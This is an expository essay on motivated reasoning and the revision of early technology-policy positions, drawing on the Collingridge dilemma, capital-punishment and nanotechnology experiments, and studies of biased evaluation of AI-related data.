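# Motivated reasoning and the revision of early positions on technology policy

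## Beliefs, public positions and evidence about new technologies

Ministers, companies, scientists and campaigners tend to say what governments should do about a new technology before anyone knows much about its effects. Some revise their positions as evidence comes in over the following years or decades. Many do not, and it is hard for outsiders to tell whether they are being stubborn or have good grounds. Since at least the 1950s, psychologists have studied how wishes and earlier commitments affect the way people weigh evidence. Scholars of technology policy have asked why societies find it so hard to correct a technological choice after they have made it.

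A position is a publicly stated view of what to do about a technology. Much confusion about who has "changed their mind" comes from failing to distinguish a position from the beliefs behind it.

### Four things that can change

In an invented example, an adviser to a transport ministry signs an open letter calling on the government to license delivery drones, small pilotless aircraft that carry parcels to people's homes. The proposal would require companies to have a permit to fly them over a town. When she signs, she thinks there is a 70% chance that drones will injure more people than the vans they replace. She also believes a company should not impose a risk on passers-by who gain nothing from it. Parliament passes a licensing law the following year.

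Suppose two years of trials produce fewer injuries than she feared, and her estimate falls from 70% to 30%. Her factual belief has changed, but she may still want licensing, because her objection to imposing risks on passers-by never depended on drones being worse than vans.

Now suppose there are no trials, but her father becomes housebound and needs medicines that a drone could bring within the hour. She comes to care more about access and less about the consent of passers-by. Her values have changed, but her estimate of the injuries can stay at 70%. She might still support the permits, though with less conviction.

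People can change their public position without changing their beliefs or values. For example, an adviser who signed a letter supporting licensing might remove her name to keep her post if a new minister dislikes the policy. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes the economist Timur Kuran's term for this, "preference falsification", which means selecting a public preference that differs from one's private preference. The adviser could also stop believing in the letter but leave her name on it, and outsiders would see no change.

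Finally, the adopted policy can change without anyone changing their mind. For example, Parliament might repeal the drone licensing law as part of a budget deal, even though no member's view of drones has changed. A law can also stay in force after people have abandoned the beliefs that led to it, because nobody finds the time to repeal it.

Survey experiments show that people can change a factual belief substantially while a related attitude barely changes. *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation* (Coppock, Gross and colleagues, 2023) reports eight such experiments, with 17,681 participants in total, run during the last two months of the 2020 US election campaign. On each topic, some participants saw a widely shared piece of misinformation, some saw the same item followed by a fact-check from the nonpartisan organisation PolitiFact, and a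 control group saw neither. Everyone then rated their belief in the claim from 0 (certain that it is false) to 100 (certain that it is true), and rated how warmly they felt towards the politicians and groups in the story. The fact-checks lowered false beliefs by 10.5 points on average, and about two thirds of that effect remained a week later. Warmth towards the politicians and groups changed by less than a quarter of a point on a scale of the same length.

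That study concerned feelings about politicians, so its findings may not apply to views on licensing drones. The gap also does not prove that anyone was unreasonable, because a voter who learns that one story about a candidate was false has learned little about the candidate.

The distinction also matters for reading research, because a finding about beliefs, public positions or policy may not hold for the other two. A psychologist with a 100-point scale measures beliefs, a historian who reads speeches and open letters studies public positions, and a count of votes in parliament records policy.

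### Why people take positions early

Anyone who wants to influence a technology has a practical reason to speak before the evidence is available. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave the standard explanation in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. A society can steer a technology most easily at the start, when it knows least about the harm the technology may do. By the time the harm is clear, control has become slow and expensive. Collingridge called this the dilemma of control, and others now call it the Collingridge dilemma. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his summary of the early stage, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

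Early in a technology's life, regulators know too little about its effects. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that a young technology is still changing, and that its effects show only once companies build it, sell it widely and make it part of social and economic life. By then, people and firms with an interest in the technology have the power to resist new rules. Other technologies may also have come to depend on it, a condition Collingridge named entrenchment. In the drone example, the ministry could rewrite the rules in the first year with a single circular, since three firms fly only forty aircraft between them, but nobody has any injury figures to base the rules on. Ten years later the figures exist, but so do warehouses at the edge of every town and several thousand jobs, and the pharmacies have closed their village branches.

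Writers on technology law often mention a "pacing problem" alongside the Collingridge dilemma. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes it as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) treats the dilemma as more or less a restatement of the pacing problem. The two seem worth distinguishing, though, because a parliament that could legislate overnight would have no pacing problem but would still not know in the first year of drones what effects they would have.

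Governments now face the same choice over artificial intelligence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international team led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls it the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, but waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed to serious harm.

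Taking an early position is therefore not in itself a sign of bias. An adviser who signs a letter supporting licensing in the first year, and a colleague who signs a rival letter against it, are both acting on uncertain judgments at the only time when policy can easily follow them. Waiting also has consequences, since it lets the technology become established on whatever terms its makers choose.

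People who cite Collingridge's dilemma as a law of nature overstate it. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, find that it rests on three assumptions, about time, knowledge and who has the power to act, and they doubt that all three still hold. They also note that Collingridge never specified very clearly what counts as "early" or "late". *Social Control of Technological Risks* tests the idea against about forty years of regulation and concludes that the tension is real but far from absolute. New machines often do harm in familiar ways, so regulators who already understand what exhaust fumes do to lungs need not wait to see what a new engine's fumes will do. Pollution control has usually lagged behind the polluting activity and then caught up, but the article counts this as a success only where the environment could withstand the delay.

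Collingridge did not think the dilemma hopeless. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that many authors cite the dilemma but few engage with the rest of his argument, which was largely about making decisions that people can later undo. He advised keeping several technical options open and preferring those with a low "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy if the decision proves mistaken. Where nobody can know that cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, so that a mistake wastes less money. Many small units therefore have an advantage over a few huge ones, even if they are somewhat less efficient.

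A reversible decision helps only if somebody notices the mistake and is willing to say so. Collingridge recognized this and listed the dogmatism of experts among the obstacles to controlling technology. Genus and Stirling recount one of the cases behind his concern. In the 1930s, Kehoe was the leading scientific authority on lead in the environment, and his findings came to set the limit for safe exposure. The limit was wrong, but few others were in a position to correct it because he dominated the field.

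### Why the evidence is slow to settle anything

Even people who follow a new technology closely may get little evidence to learn from. *Social Control of Technological Risks* notes that the benefits of innovation tend to be concrete, immediate and enjoyed by particular people, while the harms tend to be delayed, spread thinly over many people and often unanticipated. A supporter can therefore point to results in the first year, while an opponent may have to wait a long time for any evidence and is hard to prove wrong in the meantime.

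Severe accidents are a harder case because they are rare. If a national drone fleet killed a bystander once every ten years on average, the chance of three years without a death would be about 74%. At one death every hundred years, it would be about 97%. An adviser who believes the higher rate and a colleague who believes the lower one should therefore both expect three years without a death, and that outcome gives neither much reason to change their mind.

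Nuclear power shows how a technology's safety record can leave disagreement about it unresolved. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts one large failure of a commercial reactor in the United States, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, and reports zero projected deaths from its radiation. The article describes nuclear power's safety record as a remarkable success but acknowledges continuing dissent. People who opposed reactors in the 1970s may take the accident as proof that the safeguards failed, while supporters may take the absence of deaths as proof that they worked. With so few accidents, the record puts little pressure on either group to change its position. Near misses and minor failures provide some further evidence, which is why operators of reactors and airliners track them.

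Sometimes a policy also produces evidence that seems to support it. Genus and Stirling describe Collingridge's "hedging circle" in energy planning. Planners forecast generous growth in electricity demand as a precaution, and build power stations to meet it. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more, so demand rises as forecast and the planners conclude that they were right. Nobody learns what demand would have been if the same money had gone into efficiency or smaller local generators. The adviser's law could have a similar effect. If licensing lets only the most careful firms fly drones, a low injury count might mean that drones are safe or that the law works.

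The last difficulty is that questions about technology policy nearly always mix facts with values. Whether the government should license drones depends on how many people the aircraft will injure, but also on how many injuries are too many and who may impose them on whom. Evidence can answer only the factual part. Liebert and Schmidt observe that experts often talk at cross-purposes because they do not reflect on the values they presuppose, so a dispute about values may be mistaken for one about data. Collingridge thought it normal for experts to disagree and saw nothing wrong in a scientist arguing for a policy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more cautious, assessing the evidence without making specific policy recommendations. A scientific panel can separate the two more easily than an adviser, whose job is to say what the minister ought to do.

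### Terms for describing how people revise

A credence is how probable a person thinks a claim is, expressed as a number from 0 to 100%, such as the adviser's 70%. Updating means changing a credence in response to new evidence, as the adviser did when she lowered hers to 30% after the trials. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives how much a piece of evidence should change a credence.

Motivated reasoning is reasoning in which the wish to reach a particular conclusion affects how a person seeks, judges or remembers evidence. The psychologist Ziva Kunda gave the idea its modern form in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), which distinguishes two kinds of goal. A directional goal is the wish to reach a particular conclusion, such as "the letter I signed was right", while an accuracy goal is the wish to reach the correct conclusion, whatever it is. Some political scientists say that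 all reasoning is motivated, since it always serves one goal or the other. In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) use the term in its more common, narrower sense, which covers only cases where a directional goal dominates and biases the judgement. They also think it likely that the same person can hold both goals at once. An adviser, for example, may sincerely want the true injury figures and also hope that they vindicate her.

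Belief perseverance means continuing to hold a belief after the evidence that produced it has been discredited. If her 70% came from a crash study that its authors later withdrew, and she still says 70% without new evidence, her belief has persevered. A public commitment is a statement or act, known to others, that ties a person to a position. Her signature is a public commitment, though it would have been a weaker one on an unpublished memo.

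Suppose the trials go well and the adviser keeps her name on the letter. She may have read the results and found them weak, because the companies ran the trials themselves and flew only in good weather. She may accept the results in full and base her position on whether passers-by consent. She may have privately changed her mind but fear the headlines. Or she may have searched the trial report for faults that she would have excused in a report that agreed with her. These four cases would look the same to an observer, and she could offer respectable arguments in each, since Kunda argues that even a biased reasoner needs a justification that seems reasonable. Removing her name would not reveal how she had reasoned either, because she might do that to please the new minister.

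Hutmacher and colleagues list how to identify motivated reasoning in a given judgement among their field's open questions. For technology policy, the practical questions are when a refusal to revise a position reflects bias, when it reflects a fair reading of weak evidence or a value that the evidence does not bear on, and what helps when it is bias.

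## How a preferred conclusion affects the weighing of evidence

An adviser who hopes that her open letter was right has to find evidence, recall what she already knows and judge the quality of both before she can conclude that it was. Kunda proposed that the hope affects these steps rather than the conclusion directly. Someone who wants a particular conclusion searches her memory for beliefs and rules that would support it, sometimes combines them into new beliefs, and accepts the conclusion if the resulting case would persuade a dispassionate observer. She feels objective because she does not notice that a different hope would have brought different memories to mind.

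In the 1970s, critics pointed out that people in all the experiments on wishful thinking might have drawn flattering conclusions only because those conclusions fitted what they already believed. Kunda thought the dispute had lasted so long partly because few researchers had asked how a wish could change a belief. She tried to separate the two explanations by having men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found the article less convincing than women who drank little. Among men, who presumably held much the same beliefs about caffeine, coffee drinking made no such difference. The difference among women appeared only when the article described the health risk as serious.

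People need a justification that seems reasonable, which limits how far their wishes can change their beliefs. In another experiment that Kunda describes, students watched a man get a perfect score in a history quiz. Compared with students who expected him as a partner, those who expected to play against him rated him lower, thought luck mattered more, and thought the average student was better at the game. But they still rated him above average, because they had seen his score.

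People with very little information may be unable to justify the conclusion they prefer. In one experiment, men who knew little about a woman except her tastes in things like food and colours liked her no more when they expected to date her than when they expected only a brief meeting. Earlier experiments with fuller descriptions had found that people do like someone more when they expect to date them. Hutmacher and colleagues report that motivated reasoning seems most common when information is ambiguous. There is usually plenty of ambiguous information about a new technology, such as results from short trials and conflicting expert opinions.

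### Where bias can enter

A preferred conclusion can first affect which evidence people choose to read. *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) reports two experiments with 126 and 136 students from introductory political science courses at Stony Brook University. Each student could open eight of sixteen hidden arguments about gun control or affirmative action. Labels showed which group had supplied each argument, such as the National Rifle Association or Citizens Against Handguns. The researchers asked the students to be even-handed so that they could explain the issue to other students. The most politically knowledgeable third still took 70 to 75% of their arguments from their own side.

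Hutmacher and colleagues find that, across the wider literature, people generally prefer information that supports their views, though the size of the preference varies widely between studies. Some people read their opponents to monitor them or to explain their arguments away. The adviser might study the drone companies' reports closely for either reason, so her reading list would be weak evidence of how fair she is.

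A preferred conclusion can also affect what people remember. In an experiment by Kunda and two colleagues, students who had come to see introversion as desirable recalled more occasions on which they had been shy or solitary, and recalled them faster, than those who had come to see extraversion as desirable. But memory seems to be a minor source of bias overall. Hutmacher and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others, in which people remembered congenial information only slightly better than uncongenial information. They point out that an unwelcome fact can be worth remembering for someone who expects to have to rebut it.

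Wanting a particular conclusion may also affect which rules of inference come to mind. Psychologists often use a puzzle in which a witness says that the cab in a hit-and-run accident was green. Suppose the witness identifies colours correctly 80% of the time, but only 15% of the city's cabs are green. In 100 accidents, the witness would correctly call 12 cabs green (80% of 15) and wrongly call 17 green (20% of 85), so a report of "green" would be right 12 times in 29, or about 41% of the time. Most people ignore the 15%, which statisticians call the base rate. Kunda describes an experiment in which participants who had to answer as the green cab company's lawyer did use the base rate, and gave much lower estimates when green cabs were rare. She adds that they may simply have thought harder, since the experiment could not show whether they would have ignored a base rate that hurt their client.

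The evidence is better on how closely people examine each item. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spend longer on arguments that contradict their beliefs, try harder to refute them and then judge them weaker. Taber and Lodge had students rate eight arguments while a computer secretly timed them. On average, students spent only one or two seconds longer on unwelcome arguments, a difference that could be due to chance. Knowledgeable students and those with strong views spent four to seven seconds longer, an increase of 25 to 50%. In the second experiment, students also wrote down their thoughts about four of the arguments. They had far more thoughts about unwelcome arguments than welcome ones, and almost all their thoughts about the unwelcome ones were disparaging.

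Finally, a person has to stop searching for evidence. The psychologist Arie Kruglanski called this "freezing" and argued that people with different goals follow much the same line of reasoning but stop at different points. Kunda agreed that wanting a particular conclusion can lengthen or shorten the search, but thought it could also lead people to use different beliefs and rules from the start.

Checking some evidence more carefully than the rest can bias a conclusion even if every judgement is sound. Suppose an adviser has twenty studies of drone safety, ten favourable and ten unfavourable, and four in each group have a serious flaw that only a careful reader would find. If she checks all twenty, she is left with six on each side. If she dislikes drones and checks only the favourable ones, she is left with six favourable studies and ten unfavourable. She could defend each rejection to a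 colleague, because all four studies she rejected were flawed. Her mistake was failing to check the unfavourable studies, and nobody could see that by reading her criticisms.

Wanting to be right does not always prevent motivated reasoning. Kunda reviews experiments in which people relied less on first impressions if they knew, before seeing the information, that they would have to justify their judgements. But the people in those experiments had no reason to prefer one answer. She suspected that people who want to be accurate but also want a particular answer might put the extra effort into justifying that answer better, though in 1990 nobody had seriously tested this. Later studies that Hutmacher and colleagues review suggest that incentives and prompts to be accurate can still reduce motivated reasoning to some degree.

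### Two invented studies of capital punishment

Much of this research goes back to a 1979 experiment in which Lord, Ross and Lepper studied what happens when people on opposite sides of an issue read the same mixed evidence. They predicted that people would judge evidence to be stronger when it agreed with what they already believed (biased assimilation), and that the two sides would end up further apart (attitude polarization).

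Guess and Coppock (2020) describe the original procedure in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash*. The original researchers surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 48 with firm, consistent views, half for capital punishment and half against. Each student read about two studies that the researchers had made up, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other that it did not. One study used figures over time and the other compared different states. The researchers varied which method went with which result, so that neither conclusion always had the better method.

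Students first saw a card with only a study's result and rated, on a scale from −8 to 8, how it had changed their views. A second card described the method and some criticisms of it. They then rated how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was, wrote a short explanation, and again reported how their views had changed. They did the same for the other study.

Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure online in 2014 with 118 people. The table gives both sets of results. In the first two rows, a positive number means the group preferred the study that found a deterrent effect. In the last row, it means the group reported becoming more favourable to capital punishment.

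| | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in how well conducted the studies seemed | 3.1 | −1.8 | 3.2 | −2.8 |
| Difference in how convincing they seemed | 3.2 | −2.2 | 4.1 | −2.2 |
| Reported change in view of capital punishment | 1.5 | −1.7 | 2.6 | −3.1 |

The 1979 experiment fits Kunda's view that people can reach a preferred conclusion only if they can find a reasonable justification for it. After reading only a study's result, both supporters and opponents of capital punishment said they had moved towards that result, even when they disliked it. Opponents reported a shift of 0.4 points in favour of capital punishment after reading a card that described a deterrent effect. Once they had read the study's details and criticisms, they reported that the same study had moved them 0.9 points the other way. The criticisms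 gave them a respectable reason to reject the result, but the researchers had supplied those criticisms, so the experiment does not show that the students would have thought of any themselves.

The bottom row of the table is much less secure than the other two. Lord and colleagues asked students how their views had changed instead of comparing their views at the start and end. People may not be good at noticing such changes in themselves. A student who has just found a reason to dismiss the other side may feel surer of her view and report a shift, yet give the same answer as before when asked how strongly she supports the death penalty. She may also use the question as another chance to say which side she is on.

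Later studies suggest that findings of polarization depend on how it is measured. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial biased assimilation in four studies, and polarization in people's own reports of how their views on capital punishment had changed. But according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared views before and after has found polarization. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, count a shift from a moderate view to an extreme one as genuine polarization, but not a shift from neutral to moderate. They found that genuine polarization occurs infrequently after mixed evidence.

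Guess and Coppock also object that the original experiment had no control group. All 48 students read both studies, so nobody can tell what effect either study had. In their own larger experiment, they randomly assigned people to read different mixtures of reports, from two that found deterrence to two that found the opposite. Among people with moderate views, each report shifted belief in deterrence by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, in the direction of the report's finding. The estimates for people with extreme views were in the same directions but less precise. Support for capital punishment itself barely changed in either group. The fact-checking experiments by Coppock and his colleagues found a similar gap between beliefs and attitudes.

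### Judging unfairly and still moving

People can mark down unwelcome evidence and still be persuaded by it. The adviser might call the drone companies' trials badly designed and still lower her credence from 70% to 65%. A colleague who likes drones might call them excellent and go from 30% to 25%. They would still be 40 percentage points apart, but both would have moved in the direction of the evidence.

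In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2021) uses many randomized experiments to argue that people who disagree about a policy usually respond to new information in the same direction and by about the same small amount. He disputes the idea that trying to persuade opponents makes them more stubborn, and lists Taber and Lodge's work among the research he thinks is wrong.

To avoid the problem with self-reported change, Taber and Lodge compared answers to six questions before and after the task. They then calculated the slope relating the second score to the first. If nobody changed, the slope would be 1, and a slope above 1 means that people moved away from the middle. Among the most knowledgeable third of students who rated arguments on affirmative action, the slope was about 1.27, so their positions had become roughly 27% more extreme. Students whose ratings were most lopsided also became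 more extreme, while those who rated both sides evenly did not.

This is better evidence of polarization than the 1979 experiment provides, but it also lacks a comparison with students who read only one side or nothing, because every student got a balanced set of arguments. Students may have polarized because they spent time thinking about an issue they cared about, so the results do not show that an argument for gun control made its opponents more opposed.

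Using gun control and capital punishment poses another problem, because students who study politics may have weighed the familiar arguments years earlier, and a low rating could simply reflect that earlier thinking. Stanley, Henne and colleagues (2019), in *Resistance to Position Change, Motivated Reasoning, and Polarization*, therefore chose five less heated issues, including drone strikes, the gold standard and fracking. Their 3,001 participants read a neutral description, chose a side, rated how compelling various reasons were on a scale from 1 to 9, and then chose again. Participants saw eight reasons for their own side, eight for the other side, or all sixteen.

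Of the thousand people who saw both sides, 85 changed position. The 915 who kept their position rated the reasons for it higher than the reasons against it. The same was true of 234 people who said they had based their first choice on no reasons, so earlier deliberation is a less likely explanation for their ratings. Those who switched showed no clear preference for their original side's reasons.

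These numbers may make people look more rigid than they are, because a choice between "support" and "oppose" does not record a shift from very confident to doubtful. The direction of causation is also unclear. People might keep their position because they rate its reasons highly, or rate the reasons highly because they intend to keep the position. Still, lopsided ratings accompanied even a first choice made minutes earlier, on an issue that many participants knew little about.

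Biased assimilation has replicated well over several decades and many subjects. Ditto, Liu and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analytic Comparison of Partisan Bias in Liberals and Conservatives*, pooled 51 experiments on political bias with over 18,000 participants, and Hutmacher and colleagues cite the result as support for the general tendency. *Seeing the same evidence differently* (2026) treats the effect as well established and examines whether moral conviction alters it. The claim that mixed evidence pushes people's views further apart has replicated much less well.

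It is less certain how much of the effect comes from wishes, since people often want their existing beliefs to be true. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment that measured separately whether people thought a policy worked and whether they supported it. Participants then judged the methods of an invented study, some knowing its result and some not. Both their beliefs and their preferences contributed to the bias. It is a separate question whether letting a prior belief affect such a judgement is reasonable.

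### Technological breakdowns and tables about AI

Few of these experiments concern technology. *Biases in the Assimilation of Technological Breakdowns* (Plous, 1991) is an early exception. Plous gave supporters and opponents of a technology the same description of a breakdown that had stopped short of catastrophe. Supporters focused on the safeguards having worked, and opponents on the breakdown having happened at all. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power can differ over the Three Mile Island accident in the same way.

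The chance of a catastrophe is roughly the rate of breakdowns multiplied by the chance that the safeguards fail. A contained breakdown is some evidence that breakdowns are more common than people thought and that safeguards are more reliable. A fair reader would adjust both estimates and recalculate the product, which could go up or down. A reader who prefers one conclusion can adjust only the estimate that supports it without saying anything false.

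People might agree more about plain numbers than about breakdowns, which are ambiguous. Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, tested this in Germany with two online experiments, of 1,692 and 2,464 people. Participants first answered questions about their attitudes to AI and whether the government should regulate it more strictly. They then looked at a small table of results and said which of two procedures had performed better.

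One table compared two procedures for handling parking permit applications. The first had 348 satisfied and 98 dissatisfied applicants, and the second had 202 satisfied and 41 dissatisfied. The first had more satisfied applicants, but the second did better because it satisfied 83% of its applicants, compared with 78% for the first. Some participants saw the procedures labeled "Municipality A" and "Municipality B", while others saw the same figures attributed to specialized clerks and a fully automated AI system. The researchers also swapped the rows, so that AI did better for some participants and worse for others. Similar tables compared self-driving cars with conventional ones, and AI with psychiatric experts at predicting whether released prisoners would commit another serious crime.

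With neutral labels, participants' attitudes to AI did not affect how well they read the parking table. When the labels mentioned AI, participants whose attitudes strongly fitted the correct answer were about 20 percentage points more likely to choose it than those who saw neutral labels. Participants whose attitudes strongly conflicted with the correct answer were more than 20 points less likely to choose it. The results for self-driving cars were similar. When the topic was predicting reoffending, participants did worse if the correct answer was unwelcome, but not noticeably better if it was welcome.

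The random labels make this a strong design, since the arithmetic is identical in every version and there is one right answer. But many people found the task hard. Participants in the parking experiment chose correctly only 52% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%. The figures were 66% for cars and 61% for reoffending. Some participants probably could not work out the table and relied on what they already thought of AI. That would produce the same pattern even if they had no preferred conclusion, particularly as the attitude questions covered AI's errors and usefulness as well as people's feelings towards it.

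Views on regulation, the nearest thing in the study to a position, had much less effect than general attitudes. Their effect was clear only for predicting reoffending, where people were up to 15 points less likely to choose an answer that went against their view. This does not necessarily mean that how people feel about a technology biases them more than what they want done about it, because the study measured general attitudes better. Hemesath and Tepe used a long, reliable questionnaire for general attitudes. They had planned to measure views on regulation with several questions, but the answers were only weakly correlated, so they used just one.

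### Whether skill with numbers helps

Dan Kahan, a legal scholar at Yale, and his colleagues argued in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017) that people who are good with numbers can be more biased when they interpret data on a political question. They gave American adults a table of results. In one version it showed whether a skin cream helped with a rash, and in another whether a ban on carrying concealed handguns reduced crime. People who scored well on a test of working with numbers read the skin cream table better than others did. On the gun table, their advantage depended on whether the right answer suited their politics, and they were more divided along political lines than people with lower scores. This suggests that difficulty with arithmetic does not fully explain the bias.

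In these tables, the wrong answer stands out because it goes with the larger number. Kahan's explanation is that numerate people accept this answer if they like it, but if they dislike it, they calculate the percentages and find that it is wrong. Less numerate people, in his account, cannot do this calculation, whichever answer they would prefer.

The idea has not held up well, though it became popular, perhaps because it explains why clever people can disagree so bitterly. In *A Preregistered Replication of Motivated Numeracy* (2021), Persson and colleagues repeated the experiment with an analysis fixed in advance and did not confirm that numerate people were more biased. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand then tested a large random sample of the US population and reported the result in *No Association Between Numerical Ability and Politically Motivated Reasoning in a Large US Probability Sample*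 (2023). Hutmacher and colleagues list this study among those that try to separate people's wishes from their prior beliefs, which Kahan's original design did not do.

Research on related abilities is just as unsettled. Hutmacher and colleagues cite some studies in which people with better scientific reasoning or more open-minded thinking were less biased, and others in which able people used their ability to defend what they already thought. Two studies from 2024 found no differences based on traits such as how much people enjoy thinking or how well they tolerate ambiguity.

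Taber and Lodge found stronger bias among knowledgeable students, but this does not support Kahan's claim, because they measured knowledge of politics. A student who knows the gun debate has counterarguments ready, which is a different advantage from being able to compare two percentages. An adviser who has spent ten years on drones may have the same advantage as that student. Training in statistics should help her read an injury table correctly, but there is no good evidence that it would make her more or less likely to be swayed by what she hopes the table shows.

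## Emotion, identity and livelihood as reasons to prefer a conclusion

In most of the experiments so far, researchers took preferences as given and studied what people did with the evidence. But preferences have causes too. The adviser might hope that drones prove dangerous because she hates their noise, because everyone she admires signed the same letter, or because her job is to run the licensing scheme.

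### Feelings about a technology

People who think a technology is very useful also tend to think it safe. Yet among technologies still in use, the riskier ones should, if anything, be more useful, because those that are both dangerous and useless seldom last. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) proposes that people base both judgements on a general feeling of liking or disliking, which psychologists call affect. The paper calls this shortcut the affect heuristic.

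If that is right, information about a technology's benefits should change how risky it seems, and information about its risks should change how beneficial it seems. To test this, 213 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. Each student then read a paragraph on each technology that described either its risks or its benefits as high or low, and rated everything again. One paragraph described the risks of nuclear power as low, citing its good safety record, the federal regulators at every plant and the absence of harm to anyone's health at Three Mile Island. Among the students who read it, the average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and the average benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02, even though the paragraph did not mention benefits.

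Individual students were less consistent than the averages suggest. Only half the paragraphs moved the rating they targeted in the intended direction. When a paragraph did, the other rating moved as the theory predicts 45% of the time, stayed the same 31% and moved the opposite way 23%.

In the preregistered study *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated a technology's benefits about 1.0 point lower after reading that it was risky, and about 0.7 points higher after reading that it was safe. They rated its risks about 0.6 points lower after reading that it was very beneficial, but no higher after reading that it had few benefits. Efendic and colleagues suggest that low benefits may not stir much feeling, or that people sense that useless technologies are rarely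 dangerous.

The effect therefore looks solid, with that one exception, but it is less clear that feeling causes it. Efendic and colleagues stress that neither their experiment nor the original shows this, and that people may simply hear "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good". Finucane and colleagues did find that students' risk and benefit ratings were more strongly opposed when they had only about five seconds for each, as would be expected if hurried people relied more on feeling. But that experiment had 54 participants, and the difference was only borderline statistically significant.

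Whatever the mechanism, people can end up counting the same evidence twice. An adviser who reads that drones can deliver insulin within the hour should raise her estimate of their benefits. If the same report also leads her to lower her estimate of the injuries drones cause, she will think she has two reasons to favour them when she has only one.

A person can dislike a technology without wanting it to be dangerous. Someone who dislikes nuclear reactors may treat that dislike as a rough clue to the danger and still be glad to hear that reactors are safe. He has a directional goal only if the good news would disappoint him. The affect experiments cannot show which of these two attitudes a participant holds.

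### Values and membership of a group

People can have a view of a technology before they know anything about it. *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008) reports a December 2006 survey of 1,862 Americans about nanotechnology, the making of things at the scale of atoms and molecules. About 1,500 of them read only a brief definition. More than 80% of this group had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology before, yet 89% had an opinion on whether its benefits outweighed its risks.

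Some researchers expected the public to warm to nanotechnology as people learned more, because the few who already knew about it liked it. Among people familiar with it, 81% thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of everyone else. But the familiar group also worried less about mad cow disease and private gun ownership, which knowing about nanotechnology could hardly explain. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people who read up on a new technology tend to be relaxed about risk already.

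They tested the effect of information directly by giving the remaining 350 or so participants two further paragraphs, one listing possible benefits, such as stronger materials and better treatments for disease, and the other possible harms, such as toxic particles and invisible monitoring devices. A questionnaire had sorted participants by their values. Individualists dislike limits on private choice and markets, while communitarians distrust the pursuit of self-interest. Hierarchs are comfortable with established authority, and egalitarians object to inequality. The table gives average opinions on a scale from 1 (the risks greatly outweigh the benefits) to 4 (the benefits greatly outweigh the risks).

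| | Definition only | Definition and balanced text |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| All participants | 2.66 | 2.65 |

*Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (*Nature Nanotechnology*, 2009) reports that the text did not change the overall average but widened the gap between two groups that had barely differed.

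Kahan's explanation is that people find it easier to believe that conduct they admire is good for society than that it is harmful. Someone who admires commerce does not want to hear that its products are dangerous, because that would justify restricting it. He and his colleagues have called a stronger version of this idea identity-protective cognition. On this account, people accept or dismiss evidence according to whether it fits their group's values, because breaking with the group would threaten their standing in it or their sense of who they are.

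Unlike the 1979 experiment on capital punishment, this one had a comparison group and did not rely on people's own reports of how far their views had moved, so it is better evidence that balanced information can push people's views further apart. But each group shifted by only 0.16 points, and the researchers used one-tailed tests, which are easier to pass than the usual two-tailed ones. The difference between hierarchs and egalitarians as a whole was significant only by a looser standard.

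People may also have diverged without protecting anything. A woman who has never heard of nanotechnology cannot connect it with her general views on industry and government, but she can once she reads that companies put it in sunscreen and that someone might use it to spy on her. Two people with different experience of industry could then honestly reach different conclusions. The experiment shows that values help predict which way people's opinions will move, but it provides less evidence of why.

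*Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) describes a related experiment in which fictional policy experts made the arguments. Participants tended to side with the expert whose values seemed closest to their own, whichever position that expert took. When both sides included experts with each set of values, participants' views tended to converge. This fits the idea that people follow their group, but trusting someone who shares your values can also be a sensible shortcut when you cannot check the science yourself.

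People's views also depended on which use of nanotechnology they had in mind. When the researchers emphasised consumer goods, individualists saw greater benefits and egalitarians saw greater risks. Emphasising the monitoring of pollution reversed this pattern. Early opinions of a technology may therefore depend on which application people hear about first. The researchers hoped that products both profitable and good for the environment would appeal to everyone, but emphasising these did not bring the groups' views together.

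### Income, career and the value of one's work

Few members of the public have much to lose if nanotechnology turns out to be harmful. People who build a technology, or whose jobs it threatens, have much more at stake. The evidence about them here is mostly testimony and argument, which can describe what it is like to have a motive but cannot show how common or strong that motive is.

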